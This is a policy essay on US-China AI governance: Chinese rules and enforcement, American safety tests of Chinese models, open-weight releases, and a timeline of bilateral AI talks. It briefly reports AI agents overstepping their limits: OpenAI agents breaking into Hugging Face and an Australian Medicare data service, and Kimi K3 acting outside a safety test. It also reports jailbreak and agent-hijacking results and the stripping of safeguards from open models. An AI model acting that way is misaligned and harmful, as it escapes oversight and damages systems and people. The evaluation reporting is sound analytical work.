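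*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that China's concern about AI risk is only for foreign consumption. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues read 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in the original languages, and left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. If China's concern were only for foreigners, its domestic documents should have differed more from the American ones.

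The strongest agreement in the study included broad topics such as transparency and reliability. A government could care about these without thinking of rogue AI, so the study supports a narrower conclusion than "Beijing fears catastrophe." The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the first framework, and did not formally measure how consistently readers classified them.

Chinese officials' attacks on Amodei's essay are harder to reconcile with a plan to slow American companies. A government with that aim might have welcomed an American executive's call for a slowdown, even while rejecting the chip controls. The officials may have cared more about the chips, but in that case slowing American companies was not their main goal.

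### What the regulator punishes

Enforcement has followed the binding rules. The CAC said that in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 items of illegal content. Its targets included unregistered services, face-swapping tools and unlabelled fakes. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified again in 2026, driven by labelling and new industry-specific rules. According to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, the products the CAC penalized included the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both for labelling violations.

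None of these publicised cases involved a model that could help build a weapon or evade its operators. Even new state testing has concentrated on everyday problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a government-led benchmark that addresses leaked data and invented facts.

This record supports the political explanation for Chinese AI regulation better than the idea that severe risk drives it. It supports a third motive, protecting people from fraud, nearly as well as the political one. Penalties for fake videos and cloned voices serve that purpose, and democratic governments punish fraud too. An American who saw every Chinese AI rule as censorship would misread many of them.

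The absence of penalties for dangerous capabilities is also weaker evidence than it looks, because China has few binding rules on them to enforce. Sheehan argued in 2023 that officials who regulate AI for one purpose acquire tools and expertise they can use for another. A regulator that can block a chatbot for its answers about Tiananmen Square could also block one for its answers about nerve gas. Chinese enforcement therefore shows Washington that Beijing can make its companies comply, but it is still unclear whether Beijing would use that power against a catastrophic risk.

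### What American tests show about Chinese models

The US government has tested several Chinese models through CAISI. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's refusals. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions that diverted them from their task.

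These large differences suggest that DeepSeek had invested much less in making its models refuse. But Chinese law regulates services, and a company can meet its requirements with filters that sit outside the model. In safety tests published in *Nature* that month, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model itself as moderately safe and said its safety improved considerably with their external risk controls. Anyone who downloads the model gets it without those controls.

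The same point helps explain CAISI's findings on censorship. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. This pattern fits domestic political control better than a plan to spread propaganda abroad. However, CAISI had earlier found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

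CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, its job includes evaluating Chinese models and looking for "malign foreign influence", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it means Chinese officials could see an American safety evaluation as marketing, much as Americans see China's framework as a bargaining chip.

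*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a joint British and American test in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, but the evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The test therefore shows that Kimi K3 was less capable and that its safeguards were inadequate, but not how much better the American safeguards would have done.

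Chinese developers disclose less about their testing than leading American developers do. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in its safety index of July 2025. It cautioned that the index rewarded voluntary disclosure, which is less customary among Chinese companies and less necessary where the state already regulates. A company that scores poorly on disclosure may still test carefully in private, but a rival government has little reason to give it credit for unpublished tests.

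### Open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot recall the copies that thousands of people have made, whereas it could withdraw a chatbot. These releases are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that concern about severe risk dominates Chinese policy.

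Chinese models already show dangerous capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. The committee adds that anyone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. DeepSeek's R1 had already scored 38.6% on a practical virology test on which people averaged 22.6%, according to the Chinese translation of *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security.

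Zhipu's release is also a test of its Seoul pledge, in which the company promised not to deploy a model whose risks exceeded its thresholds. By 2025, METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, had collected the safety policies of twelve companies, but Zhipu was not one of them. If a company never publishes its thresholds, nobody outside can show that it has crossed them, so the pledge is nearly worthless as a signal, whatever the company's managers intended.

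China's TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or bypass the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. It weighs this against the faults of closed models, whose safety rules outsiders cannot inspect. Security staff also have a practical reason to value open models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 because the safeguards on closed American models hindered the work.

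There is also a commercial motive for releasing open weights. The House committees describe it as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". American policy is similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China, according to ABC News. If releasing open weights shows that a government does not care about catastrophe, the same conclusion would apply to Washington.

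It is fairer to conclude that Beijing takes severe AI risk seriously enough to study it but has not yet put it ahead of commercial expansion. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials with that view could support open weights while fearing a rogue AI in the more distant future. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, Americans would still have to decide whether the aim was safety or keeping a military advantage.

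### What an outsider can see

American analysts can read China's published rules, its register of approved services and the penalties the CAC chooses to announce. They can also download Chinese models and test them without permission. Chinese evaluators cannot do this with the best American models, so in this respect open weights make China easier to check than the United States.

The most informative events in Chinese AI regulation are not public. When a Chinese company postpones a model, the regulator may have objected to the model's political output, worried about its hacking ability, or had nothing to do with the delay. Companies do not publish the assessments they file, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not normally say which models it rejected. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released the weights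 of Kimi K3 after the joint evaluation, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked the company about cyberattacks before the release.

Tests of released models also do not cover models that a developer has kept back or supplied to the armed forces. The House committees attached a classified annex to their report, so some officials have better information than the public. But intelligence agencies tend to collect evidence of threats, and are less likely to look for cases in which a Chinese official quietly held back a dangerous model.

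Americans who want to know more could ask for evidence that is hard to fake. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments. A published assessment of a model's ability to help make biological weapons, with enough detail for a foreign laboratory to repeat the tests safely, would reveal more than another edition of the framework. *Red Lines* proposes that the US government publish its own assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, which would give Washington a regular record of whether Chinese safeguards are improving. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler 2026) similarly argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks.

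### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China sent other governments a separate signal in July 2026, when it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. That month Xi announced measures to help developing countries build their AI capacity, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). China's legislature ratified the organization's founding agreement on 6 November, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

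Governments' responses to the organization have depended partly on what they want from AI. China presented it to developing countries as a way to share the technology instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Pakistan, which has complained that safety measures can deny countries access to technology, is a founding member. Singapore, which has close ties to both China and the United States, was still considering an invitation in September.

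Washington has done little to encourage global AI governance of any kind. Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Members of Congress who think cheap Chinese models lead to dependence will probably take the same view of an organization that helps spread them.

A rival can learn more from the organization about China's wish to lead than about its willingness to accept limits, because China would want to set standards for 29 countries just as much if it meant to exploit its position as if it meant to show restraint. TC260's framework mentions the organization as a place to coordinate rules and technical standards, so the organization could eventually matter for safety. China would send a far more persuasive signal by accepting inspections by other members, or a limit that its own companies disliked, than by ratification.

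### Would American rules help China win?

Chinese regulation has made little difference to the American argument that domestic rules would let China take the lead. On 14 September 2026, the day TC260 released its new framework, Trump posted "We are leading China, and all others" and claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. Ten days later he said that China shared his wish to leave AI as it was, although Beijing was then preparing a national AI law.

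Critics of the race argument have rarely relied on Chinese rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had slowed development before and would again. Roytburg notes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race. Amodei, who relied on chip controls to protect the American lead, added that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

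The US-based researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding had replied more directly in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023, arguing that regulation would not make the United States lose its lead, partly because Chinese developers were well behind and partly because they faced strict rules of their own. The first reason is weaker now that the House committees say the United States can no longer count on a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

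That change makes the second reason more interesting, because Chinese companies narrowed the gap while they were registering their chatbots, filtering political content and labelling their output. This shows at least that a country can regulate public AI services and still compete. A defender of Trump's position could answer that Chinese companies advanced despite the rules, with help from state money and, as the House committees allege, from capabilities copied from American models.

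The Chinese example is much less useful to Americans who want to limit training or the internal use of powerful models, because China has not adopted such limits. That could change if China's promised AI law required companies to prove a model safe before using it to build the next one, and the CAC enforced the rule against a leading developer. American opponents of a similar rule could then no longer argue that China would never accept one.

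## Whether US–China AI talks have followed domestic restraint

Governments keep most of their assessments of each other's AI policies secret, but the dates of official talks are public and allow a rough test. If restraint at home makes a rival more willing to cooperate, talks should advance after a country restrains its AI developers and stall after it deregulates. China kept adding rules and guidance between 2023 and 2026, so its policy cannot easily explain why the talks stopped and then resumed. American policy is more useful for the test because it changed direction.

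| Period | Official contact on AI | American policy at the time | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2024 | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks; officials meet once, in Geneva | Biden's order on AI is in force | Yes |
| June to December 2024 | No second meeting, but a joint position on nuclear weapons | The order is still in force | Partly |
| 2025 | Neither government announces a round of AI talks | Trump revokes the order | Yes |
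| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold talks | Trump has not replaced the order | No |
| September 2026 | Talks in New York, then agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Trump rejects new rules in public, while officials review models before release | Mostly no |
| November 2026 | A further round is due | Companies have signed the voluntary White House Accord | Outcome unknown |

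Two of the four periods with a fairly clear result fit the prediction that talks follow domestic restraint. If each period had a 50% chance of fitting, two or more would fit 69% of the time, and even all four would fit one time in sixteen. The periods are also not independent, because the same trade dispute spans several of them. Such a short record can show that talks don't require domestic restraint, but it is not enough to estimate how much restraint helps.

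### From California to Geneva

In November 2023, about two weeks after Biden signed his executive order on AI, he and Xi agreed at their summit in California to hold talks on the technology. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That same day, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.

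The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the dialogue as one way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, saw it as a specialized channel for managing risk.

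Biden's order stayed in force for another eight months without a second meeting, so the talks had stalled before Trump deregulated. Other disputes were getting in the way. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 may have prolonged the gap, but by April the two countries had imposed tariffs of more than 100% on each other's goods. Either could explain the lack of AI talks that year.

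### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, this was the two countries' first agreement on the issue and followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks.

The United States already had such a policy. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. If restraint at home encouraged cooperation, one would expect this sequence of a domestic policy, a request for a matching one and then an agreement.

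The earlier policy probably helped, because it gave American diplomats wording to offer and nobody could accuse them of asking China for something they had not accepted themselves. There is less reason to think that it changed Chinese beliefs about American intentions. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI at a conference in Seoul. The document included an almost identical line on nuclear weapons, but China, which attended, did not endorse it. The 2022 policy alone had therefore not been enough to win Chinese support. In October, the Biden administration went further with a national security memo that, according to GZERO Media, explicitly prohibited uses of AI that would take humans out of nuclear decisions. The memo may have made the American position look firmer to Beijing. But it mostly restated a two-year-old policy, and other differences between Seoul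 and Lima could explain Xi's acceptance just as well.

The different settings may explain why China agreed in Lima but not in Seoul. The Seoul document covered many other military uses of AI, and American allies had organized the conference. In Lima, China could accept a single principle as the equal of the United States. Xi may also have wanted to end his dealings with Biden on good terms shortly before Trump took office.

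Both governments probably wanted humans to control missile launches regardless of the statement. A Communist Party leader who insists on the party's command of the armed forces has at least as much reason as an American president to keep software from launching missiles. A state that planned to exploit its rival's restraint would want the same, so the statement is weak evidence about whether either side is that kind of state. Like the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, it is believable mainly because each country would act this way without an agreement.

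The 2024 understanding between the two leaders is also narrow. It does not rule out using AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, either of which could shape a human's decision, and it includes no way to check compliance. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that the two sides might discuss the understanding in more detail.

The two governments may since have widened their agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, and Bessent did not define "major". The United States again already had a related policy,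 a Pentagon directive dating from 2012 that requires human judgement over the use of force. But the Pentagon had refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use Claude in autonomous weapons, so China's military would want to know which operations count as major.

### Talks resume without new rules

The return to talks in 2026 is the clearest evidence against the prediction that talks follow domestic restraint. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and built his AI policy around beating China, yet he and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to China's foreign ministry (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

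Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

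Trump continued to reject limits on AI in public while his officials negotiated, which Roytburg took as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy were inconsistent. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it artificial intelligence.

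However, American policy was less permissive than Trump's posts suggested. By July his administration was reviewing advanced models before release, under a system that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) calls "strident, if nominally" voluntary. A Chinese official watching the administration's actions could have seen some restraint. But if the reviews began after the Beijing summit, they could help explain only the September agreement.

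The White House Accord came on 29 September, three days after the two governments announced the dialogue, so diplomacy may have led to domestic restraint. An administration that worries about losing a race might accept limits more readily once its rival is talking. Alternatively, the same alarming incidents might have led to both.

### The round planned for November

By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the November round had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have missed their own deadline.

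The signs beforehand were mixed. On 8 October Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning would not give a date or say whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to the department in charge, Beijing Daily reported. On 10 November Bessent told an American audience that the United States had begun work on the new round and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel for warnings, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. On 24 November Caixin ran an article by Abiri on what the dialogue should discuss next, with a caption that still described the round as planned for that month.

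The two sides' published agendas overlapped on incidents. In October Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cited someone involved in the negotiations on China's side. It listed three likely topics:

- shared definitions of a serious risk and of a severe loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one
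- a place for AI in wider exchanges, with more countries involved

Bessent also wanted to discuss checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary mentioned neither, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip controls, including those on Chinese use of data centres abroad. At the summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If the November round did slip, a lack of American safety rules would be one of several possible reasons, but not the most obvious one.

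### Fear, trade and summits

Fear of incidents, rather than domestic restraint, might have led the two governments to resume talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that concern grew in both countries after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented hacking ability in April 2026, the month before the Beijing summit. In July a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among other models that acted outside the intended limits of a safety test. Incidents involving both countries' models gave each government reason to worry about its own companies as well as its rival's. This explanation fits the agreement, since the channel the two sides agreed on is for incidents. It does less to explain why, if they were afraid, they had still not said two months later who would staff it.

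Trade bargaining explains the timing better. Spring 2025 was the worst period of the trade dispute, and the AI talks resumed after about six months of de-escalation. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that the United States had eased some chip controls and that China had suspended its export controls on rare earths until November 2026. Trade officials also ran the new talks. China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, the two countries extended a tariff truce and China promised to buy American coal.

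A Fudan University analysis expected the new talks to focus on trade issues such as export controls. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent's proposal left out chip controls. This suggests that AI safety was not simply something to trade for chips, since the two subjects should then have appeared together. The trade talks may have mattered mainly because they gave officials a reason to meet regularly.

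The two presidents also had personal reasons to want an agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump praised his "very special relationship" with Xi, and the two held hands and briefly hugged (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Leaders often need something to announce at a summit, and a dialogue on AI is easier to announce than a settlement on chips. Every advance in the talks since 2023 came at a summit or carried out a summit agreement. But summits alone are not enough, since Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 without announcing an AI dialogue.

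A plausible explanation for the talks is that incidents gave the governments a subject, calmer trade relations gave them an opportunity, and summits gave them deadlines. Changes in American safety policy add little to this explanation. But it relies on public events. Chinese negotiators might have privately asked about American testing rules or made the dialogue conditional on a promise about chips, and outsiders could not tell from the dates.

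### Why talks need less trust than limits

Whether the US and China open a communication channel is a weak test of whether restraint builds trust, because opening one requires little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the two sides do not need to establish "strategic mutual trust" before using the notification system, only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values having no channel at 2, a channel with an honest rival at 3, and a channel with a rival that sends misleading messages at 1.8. Opening the channel gains it 1 if the rival is honest and loses it 0.2 if not, so it should open the channel whenever it puts the chance of honesty above 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. In the earlier example of a limit on AI development, the receiver had to be 67% sure that its rival was restrained. A government that put both chances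 at 30% should therefore agree to the channel and refuse the limit.

Talks may require even less trust than that, because even an exploitative government does not want a malfunctioning model to start a war it has not chosen. Such a government may also attend to learn about its rival. At an Asia Society event, Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, defended the dialogue as a way to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A government's decision to attend AI talks is therefore almost no evidence that it is restrained.

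A channel also helps only if the other government answers. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments also have not published a definition of a serious incident for the AI channel. According to EconoTimes, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

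Using the channel would be better evidence of good faith than creating it. A government that reported an escaped model would reveal a weakness in its security and perhaps something about the model's abilities. An exploitative government would be more tempted to stay silent, especially if the incident involved a secret military system. If Beijing or Washington promptly reported an embarrassing failure that the other had not discovered, the other would have some reason to take the reporting government's next promise more seriously.

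Domestic rules could matter in practice because a government cannot warn its rival about an incident that its own companies have not reported. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into restricted parts of an Australian Medicare data service. The government of Australia, an American ally, did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. California already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but it has no authority over the channel to Beijing. A federal law with a short reporting deadline would let Washington warn Beijing in time to prevent a misunderstanding, whatever Beijing thought of American intentions.
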